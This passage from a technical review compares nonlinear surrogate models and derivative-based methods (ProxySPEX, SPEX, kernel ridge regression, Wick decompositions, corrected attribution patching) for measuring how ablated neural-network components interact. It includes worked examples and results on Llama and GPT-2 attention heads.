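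Intervening on the KAN is a better test of what its curves contribute. Mysore (2026) does this for KANs that forecast time series, by setting connections to zero and removing the learned spline while keeping the SiLU term. For a component surrogate, a researcher could remove a curve in the same way and measure how much worse the KAN predicts new ablations. The symbolic formula needs its own test on new ablations, since a KAN can predict them well even when the formula drawn from it does not.

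## Boosted trees and kernels as nonlinear surrogates

A KAN passes each on/off indicator through a curve, but the data cover only two points on it. Decision trees and kernels do not need a curve between the two states, because a tree branches on whether a component is on or off and a kernel compares whole sets of ablated components. Butler and colleagues introduced ProxySPEX to find interactions in language models. It fits boosted trees and then converts them exactly into Fourier coefficients. They tested it mostly on masked inputs, but also on attention heads. The kernel surrogates described below have so far predicted the effects of removing training data or prompt examples, not components.

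### How ProxySPEX works

A decision tree sorts ablations by a series of splits, such as whether a certain head is on or off, and predicts a constant at each end point, or leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds only a fraction of its prediction, called the learning rate. ProxySPEX uses such a model as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of components, with each component off with probability one half, and record the network's output for each subset.
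2. Fit boosted trees to these outputs. Cross-validation, which fits the trees on part of the data and tests them on the rest, selects the depth (at most three, at most five or unlimited), the number of trees (500, 1,000 or 5,000) and the learning rate (0.01 or 0.1).
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the *k* largest.
4. Optionally, refit the retained coefficients to the data by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

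The trees identify which sets of components matter, and the last step can correct the sizes of their coefficients. On a movie-review task and an image-captioning task, about 200 coefficients gave the same fidelity as the full list.

### From a tree to Fourier coefficients

As before, *s* is +1 for a component that is on and −1 for one that is off. If a node splits on component *i*, and its branches compute *g*_on and *g*_off, then the node computes

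*g* = (*g*_on + *g*_off)/2 + *sᵢ*·(*g*_on − *g*_off)/2

The right-hand side reduces to *g*_on when *sᵢ* is +1 and to *g*_off when *sᵢ* is −1. Each leaf is a constant, so applying this rule from the leaves up to the root turns the tree into a sum of parity functions.

The redundant components B and C in the invented network from the first section make a tree of depth two. The root splits on B. If B is on, the margin is 4. If B is off, a second node splits on C and gives 4 if C is on and −1 if it is off. The second node therefore computes

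(4 − 1)/2 + *s*_C·(4 + 1)/2 = 1.5 + 2.5*s*_C

At the root, *g*_on is 4 and *g*_off is 1.5 + 2.5*s*_C, which gives

2.75 + 1.25*s*_B + 1.25*s*_C − 1.25*s*_B*s*_C

With both components on, the sum is 2.75 + 1.25 + 1.25 − 1.25 = 4. With both off, it is 2.75 − 1.25 − 1.25 − 1.25 = −1.

Component A needs only a tree with one split, which gives 0 if A is on and −2 if it is off, or −1 + *s*_A. Adding the two trees means adding their coefficients, so the complete surrogate is

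1.75 + *s*_A + 1.25*s*_B + 1.25*s*_C − 1.25*s*_B*s*_C

This reproduces all eight margins of the invented network.

Butler and colleagues took the extraction procedure from *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025), in which the Fourier form is exact for trees and approximate for other models. All the error in ProxySPEX therefore comes from fitting the trees and discarding small coefficients. A tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves, and each leaf contributes to at most 2^*d* coefficients, so *T* trees have at most *T*·4^*d* nonzero coefficients. For 1,000 trees of depth five, the limit is about a million, so the third step discards most of them. Interactions can involve at most *d* components, because each path through a tree has at most *d* splits.

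### Large interactions and their subsets

A boosted tree can capture interactions without enumerating the 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples among 96 attention heads. At each node, the fitting procedure tries each component individually and picks the split that reduces the squared error most. If components 1 and 2 interact and component 1 also has an effect on average, the tree can split on 1 first. The effect of 2 then differs between the branches, and a further split on 2 captures the interaction.

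This shortcut depends on hierarchy, meaning that a large interaction must come with large coefficients for its smaller subsets. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the sets with the *k* largest coefficients. For each set, they remove each member in turn and calculate the share of the resulting subsets that are also in the list. The rate is the average of these shares. Suppose the list contains the constant (the empty set), {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The constant and the single components count as 1. The pair counts as ½, because {1} is in the list and {3} is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4, or 7/8.

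The rate was consistently above 80% on movie reviews with masked words and on captioned images with masked words and image patches. Nearly all the large interactions could also be built up one member at a time without leaving the list. A stricter measure, which requires every subset of an interaction to be in the list, was lower and fell somewhat as the list grew. These results support the assumption for inputs, but Butler and colleagues didn't measure the rate for network components.

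This assumption can hold even when components are redundant. Ablating B or C alone has no effect on the intact network, but each has a Fourier coefficient as large as the pair's. When half the components are off, ablating B lowers the margin by 2.5 on average, because C is off in half of the samples. A tree can therefore choose B for its first split.

The signal is much weaker at the ablation fractions used for COAR. If ablating either component of a pair has no effect unless the other is also ablated, each main effect contributes *a*/(1 − *a*) times as much variance as the interaction, where *a* is the ablation fraction. This ratio is 1 at *a* = 0.5 but only 1/19 at *a* = 0.05. Boosted trees can still be fitted to such data, and the conversion to Fourier coefficients stays exact, but the first split on a redundant component is easier to miss. The size of a parity coefficient is also no longer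 a direct measure of the variance it explains.

Trees fail when a large set of features interacts but its smaller subsets have no effect. To test this, Butler and colleagues simulated functions made of ten random sets of five features, with no coefficients for any smaller set, and found that boosted trees did badly. For a single set of this kind, the output depends only on whether an odd or even number of its five members are off. Splitting on any member gains nothing until the tree has split on the other four, so a first split on a member reduces error no more than a split on an irrelevant feature. A network seems unlikely to respond to ablations in exactly this way, but interactions whose subsets have weak effects would cause a milder form of the same problem.

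They also compared boosted trees with LASSO, random forests and ordinary neural networks with one to three hidden layers. Boosted trees did far better than the others on movie reviews and on simulated functions that included every subset of each interaction. Random forests average many trees that are each fitted to the whole function, whereas boosting can fit different parts of a sum with different trees. The weak results for neural networks suggest that a nonlinear surrogate also needs a bias towards the right kind of interaction to learn from limited data.

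### SPEX, the method without trees

ProxySPEX is a cheaper successor to SPEX, which finds large Fourier coefficients without assuming hierarchy. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, used methods from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels. SPEX chooses its subsets in advance so that the outputs can be decoded:

1. It measures the output on structured groups of 256 subsets. Transforming the outputs of one group gives 256 totals, each the sum of all the Fourier coefficients that fall into the same bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
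2. It repeats the measurements with the state of certain features flipped in every subset. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features. The pattern of sign changes therefore identifies the set.
3. It removes the coefficients it has identified from the bins of two other random groupings. This can leave a single large coefficient in a bin that previously had several, so the decoding continues until it finds no more.

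Flipping one feature at a time would identify a set directly but would take *n* flips for *n* features. The error-correcting code needs only about *t*·log *n* flips, where *t* is roughly the largest set size it can recover. Kang and colleagues used *t* = 5, so the number of runs is approximately 3·256·5·log *n*, or about 20,000 for 100 features.

ProxySPEX needed 6.7 to 12.8 times fewer runs than SPEX to reach the same fidelity, depending on the task and the fidelity required, according to the conference poster by Butler and colleagues. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding.

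SPEX should be better suited to isolated high-order interactions, but Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if the large coefficients are not sparse. It also needs specially designed subsets. ProxySPEX can use random subsets from an earlier experiment, and Butler and colleagues did this with published results from 300,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. ProxySPEX could similarly reanalyze COAR's measurements without running the network again.

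ProxySPEX may no longer be the best method of its kind. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduced *ProxySHAP*, which had lower errors with both few and many runs. These were errors in estimating two game-theoretic interaction scores, which average the joint effect of a group of features over sets of other features, so they don't directly measure how well either method predicts new ablations.

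### Fidelity on masked inputs

Most of the evidence for ProxySPEX comes from masking parts of a model's input. Butler and colleagues used movie reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, with between 60 and 512 features (words, sentences or image patches) per example. They ran the model between 2·*n*·log₂*n* and 8·*n*·log₂*n* times for an example with *n* features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. They tested each surrogate on 1,000 new masks per example.

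Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX's fidelity (*R*²) was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. This would be expected if the linear surrogate's remaining error came from interactions rather than a lack of data. Words in a sentence often depend on each other, as in "never fails", so the size of the advantage may differ for filters or attention heads.

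### Pruning attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They ran separate experiments on three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each containing 96 heads. The task was the 231-question high-school US history section of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They used the first 120 questions to fit the surrogates and the other 111 to test the pruned models.

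For each group of layers, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on the 120 questions each time. The surrogate therefore describes accuracy over all the questions, whereas each of COAR's surrogates describes a single example. Each ablation took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, or roughly two and a half hours for all 5,000. A typical ablation zeroed about 48 heads, which is half of those in the group but less than 5% of the model's 1,024, and left the other 29 layers intact.

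They fitted LASSO and ProxySPEX to the same 5,000 measurements, then searched each surrogate for the set of retained heads with the highest predicted accuracy. The third method, which used no surrogate, drew 5,000 random sets of the required size and selected the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions.

ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy for every layer group and every number of heads kept. The table lists the improvements printed on the poster, but it is unclear from the poster which of the other methods they are measured against. The table also shows how much of the spectral energy (the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients) comes from single heads, from interactions within a layer and from interactions across layers.

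| Layers | Gain, 50% of heads kept | Gain, 66% kept | Gain, 83% kept | Energy from single heads | Energy within layers | Energy across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +11% | +2% | +4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | +6% | +1% | +5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | +1% | +3% | +3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The consistent advantage is encouraging, but most of the gains are small for a test of this size. If the gains are in percentage points, a gain of 1% is about one question out of 111, and the largest gain is about 12 questions. All nine comparisons use the same test questions, so they are not independent evidence. The experiment also covers only one model and one exam subject.

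Pruning tests fidelity only indirectly, because it checks the subsets that each surrogate ranks highest, which may differ from the random subsets used to fit it. Butler and colleagues did not report how well LASSO and ProxySPEX predicted accuracy under new random head ablations. The experiment therefore supports using ProxySPEX to choose heads, but does not show how much better than LASSO it predicts the model's responses to ablation.

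#### Interactions in deeper layers

The share of energy from interactions rises from 20% in layers 1–3 to 33% in layers 14–16 and 49% in layers 30–32. Nearly all of this increase comes from interactions within a layer. In layers 30–32, interactions within a layer have about four times the energy of interactions across layers, although there are about half as many pairs of heads within layers (1,488) as across them (3,072).

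Under this sampling, the variance of the surrogate's predictions equals the energy excluding the constant term. A linear surrogate could therefore explain at most about half of the variance in ProxySPEX's predictions for the last three layers, compared with 80% for the first three. These shares describe the fitted trees, so they would differ from the model's real shares if the trees missed some interactions or fitted chance patterns in the 5,000 measurements.

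Butler and colleagues' ablation method may also create some interactions within layers. After zeroing heads, they multiplied the outputs of the remaining heads in that layer by the inverse of the proportion kept. With 16 of 32 heads on, the factor is 2. Ablating one more raises it to about 2.13, which increases the contribution of the other 15 heads by about 7%. A head's effect therefore depends on how many others in its layer are on, even if their computations are unrelated. They used the same rule in all three groups, so it explains the increase with depth only if the later layers are more sensitive to this rescaling.

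Measuring accuracy instead of margins could add more interactions because accuracy can saturate. Repeating the experiment without rescaling and with the average margin as the output would show how much of the pattern remains.

### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel surrogate predicts the output for a new ablation from the outputs of similar ablations. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, used this approach to predict how removing training tasks changes a model's performance. Their radial basis function kernel measures the similarity of two subsets as

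*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−*γ*·‖*x* − *x*′‖²)

For on/off indicators, the squared distance is the number of elements whose states differ. With *γ* = 0.1, two subsets that differ in ten elements have a similarity of e^(−1), or 0.37. The prediction for a new subset *x* is

*g*(*x*) = Σ *θᵢ*·*k*(*x*⁽*ⁱ*⁾, *x*), with *θ* = (*K* + *λI*)^(−1)*F*

Here *x*⁽*ⁱ*⁾ is the *i*-th measured subset, *F* is the list of measured outputs, *K* is the table of similarities between all measured subsets, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty *λ* prevents the weights *θ* from fitting every measurement exactly. Cross-validation selects both *λ* and *γ*.

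The Fourier expansion shows which interactions this kernel favours. Each element contributes a factor of 1 to the similarity if its states match and e^(−*γ*) if they differ. With *s* = ±1 as before, this factor is

(1 + e^(−*γ*))/2 + *ss*′·(1 − e^(−*γ*))/2

Multiplying the factors for all elements gives a sum over every possible set, and each extra member multiplies a set's weight by *r* = (1 − e^(−*γ*))/(1 + e^(−*γ*)), which is about 0.05 for *γ* = 0.1. The kernel therefore gives more weight to interactions among fewer elements, and equal weight to all interactions of the same size. It doesn't need the hierarchy that helps boosted trees, but it cannot give weight to a few pairs and leave out the rest.

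### What linear surrogates leave out

Zhang and colleagues expand the test loss to second order around the full training set to show how interactions affect a linear fit. The slope they obtain for a task is the effect of removing it alone plus *a* times the sum of its interactions with all other tasks, which matches the slope derived earlier for components that interact in pairs. For training tasks, this result is approximate because of higher-order effects and the limited number of samples.

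With 96 elements, the linear fit compresses 4,560 pairwise interactions into 96 sums. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in these sums, and even when they don't, a reader cannot tell which pairs they came from. If the interactions are close to zero, the linear slopes match influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how removing a training example changes a prediction. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on a simple two-class problem, where the two methods' correlations with the real effects of removing single examples were 0.98 and 0.97.

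Another experiment used a small transformer trained on a quadratic formula in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. With ordinary training, the curvature of the loss grew, the linear approximation failed, and the linear surrogate's correlation with the real outcomes eventually fell to 0.01. With two training methods that limit curvature, the correlation stayed fairly stable. The kernel surrogate remained accurate under all three training methods.

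### Measured gains for tasks, prompts and modalities

The table compares how well linear and kernel surrogates ranked subsets by measured outcome. The scores are Spearman correlations averaged over five runs, where 1 means the predicted and measured rankings agree completely.

| Setting | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic formula | 0.44 | 0.52 |
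| Prompt examples, sentiment | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Prompt examples, coin flips | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Ten robot-control tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel did better in every setting, but the gain was usually between 0.04 and 0.12. The result for modular addition is uncertain because the kernel's standard deviation there was also 0.12. Zhang and colleagues also report lower residual errors, for example 1.0 instead of 4.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 instead of 0.2 on robot control.

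Training a model on every subset would take too long, so they estimated most outcomes from gradients of a single model. The relative error of the underlying approximation averaged between 0.4% and 2.4%, depending on the setting. Component attribution involves no retraining, so it doesn't need these gradient-based estimates.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution*, extended the kernel to data in which each training sample has several modalities, such as a satellite image and a table of traffic statistics. A researcher can remove a whole sample or just one of its modalities. Their method, SKS, multiplies two kinds of similarity:

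*K* = exp(−*γ*₁ · number of samples present in only one of the two subsets) × exp(−*γ*₂ · number of differing modalities in samples present in both)

Removing a whole sample therefore counts once, however many modalities it has. For two modalities, the kernel is provably valid if *γ*₂ is positive and *γ*₁ is at least ½·log[(3 − e^(−*γ*₂))/(1 + e^(−*γ*₂))]. When *γ*₂ = 1, for example, the bound on *γ*₁ is about 0.33. SKS scores a modality by the difference between the predictions with and without it, which avoids the problems with derivatives that affect KAN surrogates.

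SKS ranked subsets better than a linear surrogate in all twelve cases tested, which were traffic-accident prediction in six US states and six other tasks that combine text, audio, images or tables. The smallest improvement was from 0.66 to 0.73 and the largest from 0.21 to 0.62. On three of the states, SKS did 9.6% better than a plain kernel that ignored the grouping. If that is a relative gain, the plain kernel accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over the linear surrogate, so most of the benefit in those states came from using a nonlinear surrogate.

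### Applying kernels to components

These papers vary training data and prompt examples, so they support kernel surrogates in general but don't test them on components. The SKS kernel could be adapted naturally to components by replacing samples with layers and modalities with heads. The adapted kernel could distinguish removing a whole layer from removing some of its heads.

Kernels look less suitable for tens of thousands of filters. If every run ablates 1,136 of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, two random subsets differ in about 2,158 filters, with a standard deviation of 14, so all pairs of subsets are almost equally similar. A small *γ* makes the kernel almost linear over these slight differences, while a *γ* large enough to magnify them makes all these similarities practically zero. The similarity table for 100,000 runs would also have ten billion entries.

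The Llama experiment is a much better size for a first test of a kernel. Random subsets of its 96 heads differ in 48 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so their similarities vary more. The table of similarities between 5,000 runs has only 25 million entries, and we could use the same measurements to compare the kernel with LASSO and boosted trees on new head ablations.

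## Measuring interactions without fitting a surrogate

A nonlinear surrogate estimates interactions from a large batch of random ablations. A researcher who already suspects that certain components interact can measure their interactions directly, by ablating each one alone and then ablating them together. Researchers can also use derivatives to estimate the effects of many ablations without running each one.

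### Planned joint ablations

Measuring one pairwise interaction takes four runs. Pairs can share some of these runs, so measuring every pair among *n* components takes 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 runs per example. With a fixed replacement value such as zero, the result is exact for that example.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports such measurements for all 15 pairs of six attention heads in a particle-jet classifier. For one pair, the separate drops in the output score add up to 2.244, but ablating both heads lowers the score by only 0.732, an interaction of −1.512. Two heads that could each do the job alone would have a positive interaction, though the paper calls this negative one redundancy. At least one head in the pair must lower the score by 1.122 or more when ablated alone, so also ablating the other raises the score by at least 0.39.

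Ablating heads in pairs can also reveal heads that single ablations miss. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 45 pairs of ten heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit with mean ablation. Three of the heads had almost no effect alone but contributed substantially in pairs. One was head 9 of layer 9, a name mover.

These measurements describe one kind of ablation. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports clear interactions between zeroed components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. But in all five test cases, zeroing the components had a substantially different effect from patching them.

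### One component against a group

Testing a component against a whole group takes fewer runs than testing every pair. Gong and colleagues did this with a method they call conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are ablated. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small and the other 141 heads, this takes 284 runs per prompt. Measuring each pair of a name mover and another head would take 568 runs and miss any higher-order interactions.

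To check whether the result depends on the chosen group, Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The score for identifying the backups fell from 0.941 to 0.40, slightly below chance. With the original name movers, holding the normalisation layers at their original scale raised the score to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the signal. The method was much less accurate elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four mechanisms, the rank correlation between a head's growth in effect and the repair it carried out averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in 11 of them.

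The group can also be everything in the network other than the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues put a head's output from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and its output from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. For head 9 of layer 9, the first swap lowered the score by 0.29 and the second raised it by 2.58. The difference, 2.28, measures how much the rest of the network compensates for the head's loss. On the same task in GPT-2 medium, rankings of heads by these two effects had a correlation of 0.15. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differed by a single word.

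### GCPD and GWPD

Resample ablation has no single "off" value, so its interactions are averages over random replacements. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) proposes two ways to organise these averages and gives formulas for any number of variables. The Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD) explains a network's average output over a dataset, and the Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD) explains its output for particular values.

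Let *X* and *Y* be the random inputs to two heads, and let *f*(*X*, *Y*) be the output score. In an ordinary run, both inputs come from the same prompt. Write E_same for the average over such runs and E_sep for the average when each head's input comes from a separately drawn prompt. The GCPD for two heads is

E_same[*f*] = E_sep[*f*] + *K*

The term *K* is called the generalized covariance. If *f* is the product *XY*, it equals the ordinary covariance. For particular inputs *x* and *y*, the GWPD is

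*f*(*x*, *y*) = E_same[*f*] + (E[*f*(*x*, *Y*)] − E_sep[*f*]) + (E[*f*(*X*, *y*)] − E_sep[*f*]) + *W*

The terms in brackets belong to the separate heads, and *W* is the interaction:

*W* = *f*(*x*, *y*) − E[*f*(*x*, *Y*)] − E[*f*(*X*, *y*)] + 2·E_sep[*f*] − E_same[*f*]

For the product *xy*, this simplifies to (*x* − E[*X*])(*y* − E[*Y*]) minus the covariance of *X* and *Y*. It measures how much more the two values deviate from their averages together than they typically do.

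MacLeod and colleagues use name movers and their backups as an example of interacting heads. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the correct name is Mary. Half of the reference prompts point to Mary and half to John. The score is 4 if at least one head's input points to Mary, and 0 otherwise.

| Name mover's input | Backup's input | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 4 |
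| resampled | original | 4 |
| original | resampled | 4 |
| resampled | resampled from a different prompt | 3 |
| resampled | resampled from the same prompt | 2 |

The generalized covariance is *K* = 2 − 3 = −1, so the heads interact on average. But *W* = 4 − 4 − 4 + 6 − 2 = 0, because *W* subtracts the average interaction and the heads are just as redundant on this prompt as they are on average. Two heads can therefore have a GWPD interaction of zero without working independently.

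The sampling scheme also affects the interaction *J*, the drop from resampling both heads minus the sum of the drops from resampling each head alone. *J* is 1 if the replacements come from different prompts and 2 if they come from the same prompt, so a report of such an interaction should specify the scheme. MacLeod and colleagues interpret the original IOI experiments as roughly measuring *K*, although those experiments resampled the name movers and knocked out the backups.

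The GCPD quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows, because it needs one average for every way of dividing them into groups that share a prompt, and each average takes many runs. There are 5 such divisions for three components, 15 for four and 115,975 for ten.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activation *a* with its value on another input, *a* + *δ*. If *M* is the output score as a function of that activation, the effect is

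Δ = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*)

This takes one run per component. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect as ∇*M*·*δ*, the gradient of the score multiplied by the change in activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the activation, much like the gradient-times-parameter baseline for COAR.

To find the error, let *g*(*t*) = *M*(*a* + *tδ*), so that *t* = 0 is the original activation and *t* = 1 is the patched one. The first derivative of *g* at zero is ∇*M*·*δ*. The second is *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where the Hessian *H* is the table of second derivatives of *M* with respect to every pair of entries in *a*. Taylor's theorem then gives

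Δ = ∇*M*·*δ* + ½·*δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects attribution patching by adding the second-order Taylor term. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most *L* along the path, the remaining error is at most *L*‖*δ*‖³/6.

An attention head in Llama-3.1-8B outputs 128 numbers, so its Hessian has 16,384 entries. A Hessian-vector product makes it unnecessary to compute them all:

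1. Compute the gradient ∇*M* and keep a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply the gradient by *δ* to get a single number, ∇*M*·*δ*.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to *a*, holding *δ* fixed. The result is *Hδ*.
4. Multiply *Hδ* by *δ* and halve the result.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into *K* equal steps and apply the correction at each one. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of *K*².

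A simpler correction would use only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that, in three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). Correcting with local curvature left errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error in attribution patching therefore comes from how later layers respond to the change.

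### Accuracy of the correction

Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table shows some of their results for the five components with the largest true effects. Each error is a percentage of the range of true effects.

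| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
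| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error by 82% on IOI, the largest improvement for that model, but by only 8% on factual completion. For Pythia-410M on IOI, one step more than doubled the error because the changes in activation were too large.

Integrated Gradients, in the form used here, moves one head's activation to its new value in small steps and averages the gradient over those steps. With ten steps, it takes as many backward passes as the five-step correction. On nine tasks with smaller models, the two methods were statistically tied on seven, and the correction did better on the other two.

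Both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. But on the IOI task with Pythia-410M, Integrated Gradients still had an error of 18.47% with 35 steps, no better than with ten. Curvature probably doesn't explain the remaining error, and the estimates and measurements may describe slightly different interventions.

Better estimates also improved the selection of heads for circuits. On GPT-2's IOI task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the one-step correction found all 20. Head 11 of layer 4 had a true effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head from 27th to 12th place, closer to its true rank of 7th. On Greater-Than, five steps raised the overlap with the true top five from 70.1% to 83.2%.

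These comparisons use patching one head at a time as the standard, so they don't test whether the heads work together. Zhang and Wang also used MIB, a benchmark that keeps the highest-ranked connections, ablates the rest and measures the circuit's performance. The multi-step correction beat two gradient methods on both of MIB's measures in five of six settings. The MIB results are better evidence for whole circuits, although the correction still scores each connection separately.

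### Curvature within a component and between components

A joint patch changes several activations at once. Its second-order expansion is

Δ ≈ Σ ∇ᵢ*M*·*δᵢ* + ½·Σ *δᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢᵢδᵢ* + Σ *δᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢⱼδⱼ*

The last sum runs over pairs of different components, and *Hᵢⱼ* contains the second derivatives that involve both. Zhang and Wang's correction includes the middle sum, which describes the curvature of each component's own effect, but omits the last sum, which describes interactions.

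Suppose two components output *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1 and the score is *a*₁² + 3*a*₁*a*₂ = 4. Zeroing the first changes the score by −4, zeroing the second changes it by −3, and zeroing both changes it by −4. Attribution patching estimates the separate effects as −5 and −3. The correction adds 1 to the first estimate, which makes both exact. The corrected estimates sum to −7, while the real joint effect is −4. The difference of 3 is the interaction term *δ*₁*H*₁₂*δ*₂.

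The correction and a nonlinear surrogate solve different problems, because even a linear surrogate can exactly represent the effect of switching off a component on its own.

Measuring the interaction terms takes only *n* Hessian-vector products, although Zhang and Wang state that it would take on the order of *n*². Multiplying the Hessian by a vector that contains only component *j*'s change gives *Hᵢⱼδⱼ* for every *i*, so one product per component covers all pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1,024 products for 523,776 pairs of heads. In the example, the product for the first component is (−2, −3). Multiplying each entry by the corresponding component's change of −1 gives 2, the first component's own curvature, and 3, the interaction.

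The same algebra shows a problem with the version of the correction that takes the least computation. Zhang and Wang explain that the method is practical for large models because one product with all the changes together gives every component's correction. But each part of that product also contains the component's interactions with all the others. In the example, the batched corrections are 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 0, so the estimates become −2.5 and −1.5, both worse than before. A separate product for each head avoids this mixing but takes more computation than patching the head, which gives the exact answer. The batched version's speed therefore doesn't indicate how much computation accurate separate effects require.

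Multiplying each component's change by +1 or −1 at random avoids this, because the interaction terms then cancel on average over repeated products. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compare randomised curvature estimates of this kind with their main method, which patches a sample of components and adds the median error to the other estimates. On single prompts, the main method reduced the error for Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang too estimate each component's effect separately, and they note that accurate estimates don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

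### From a small change to a full ablation

A Hessian computed at the intact network describes curvature only at that point, but an ablation can move activations far from it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the exact interaction between a component and the information that flows around it depends on the Hessian averaged over the whole range between the two inputs. This averaging matters for dormant backups because their local interaction can be zero, as can the derivatives of a KAN fitted to them.

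The local expansion often works well even when a single head is removed entirely. When Zhang and Wang zeroed heads in GPT-2 on IOI, the correction reduced the median error from 13.2% to 2.2%. COAR's ablations are far larger. If 1,136 filters each produce a change of similar size in unrelated directions, zeroing them all produces a total change about 34 times as large as zeroing one. With the same *L*, the bound on the remainder is about 38,000 times as large.

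The expansion also assumes that a joint patch adds a change to each activation, but an ablation overwrites the activation. The difference matters for components in series. Suppose one component outputs 1, a second copies it, and the score is the second component's output. Zeroing either or both lowers the score by 1, so the interaction is −1. Adding −1 to both instead lowers the score by 2, so the interaction is zero. The network is linear, so its Hessian is zero and cannot capture the interaction that ablation produces.

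A better way to use gradients is to actually ablate one component, recompute the attribution-patching estimates for the others, and compare them with the estimates from the intact network. One forward and backward pass then estimates that component's interactions with all the others. Gong and colleagues tried this with the three name movers, using a refined form of attribution patching, and it scored 0.938 at identifying the backups, almost as high as real ablations did.

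### Cost and coverage compared with a surrogate

The table shows how much measurement each approach needs for one example or for one average score, such as accuracy over a set of questions. A gradient pass takes longer than a forward run, and a Hessian-vector product takes longer still.

| Approach | 49 convolution layers | 96 attention heads | 22,720 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate every pair | 1,226 runs | 4,657 runs | 258 million runs |
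| Test one component against all others | 98 runs | 192 runs | 45,440 runs |
| Hessian-vector products for all pairs | 49 products | 96 products | 22,720 products |
| Gradients after each single ablation | 50 passes | 97 passes | 22,721 passes |
| Random ablations for a surrogate | – | 5,000 runs (boosted trees) | 100,000 runs (COAR) |

Measuring every pair of 96 heads takes slightly fewer runs than Butler and colleagues used to fit their trees, and gives exact pairwise interactions in the intact network. Their random runs reflect a network with about half of those heads missing, but can also reveal interactions among three or more heads. For tens of thousands of filters, only the derivative methods can cover every pair, and their accuracy at that scale is untested.

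Pairwise measurements are also a poor substitute for a surrogate when many components are ablated. Suppose five components are in series, so that removing one or more of them lowers the score by 1 in total. Each of the ten pairs then has an interaction of −1. If all five are removed, the single effects and pairwise interactions add up to a predicted drop of 5 − 10 = −5, which means a rise of 5, but the real drop is 1. A surrogate fitted to large ablations would at least have had cases like this in its training data.

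A surrogate can suggest which pairs interact, and planned ablations can then check those pairs in the intact network. Checking 100 pairs takes at most 301 runs per example, far fewer than fitting the surrogate did.

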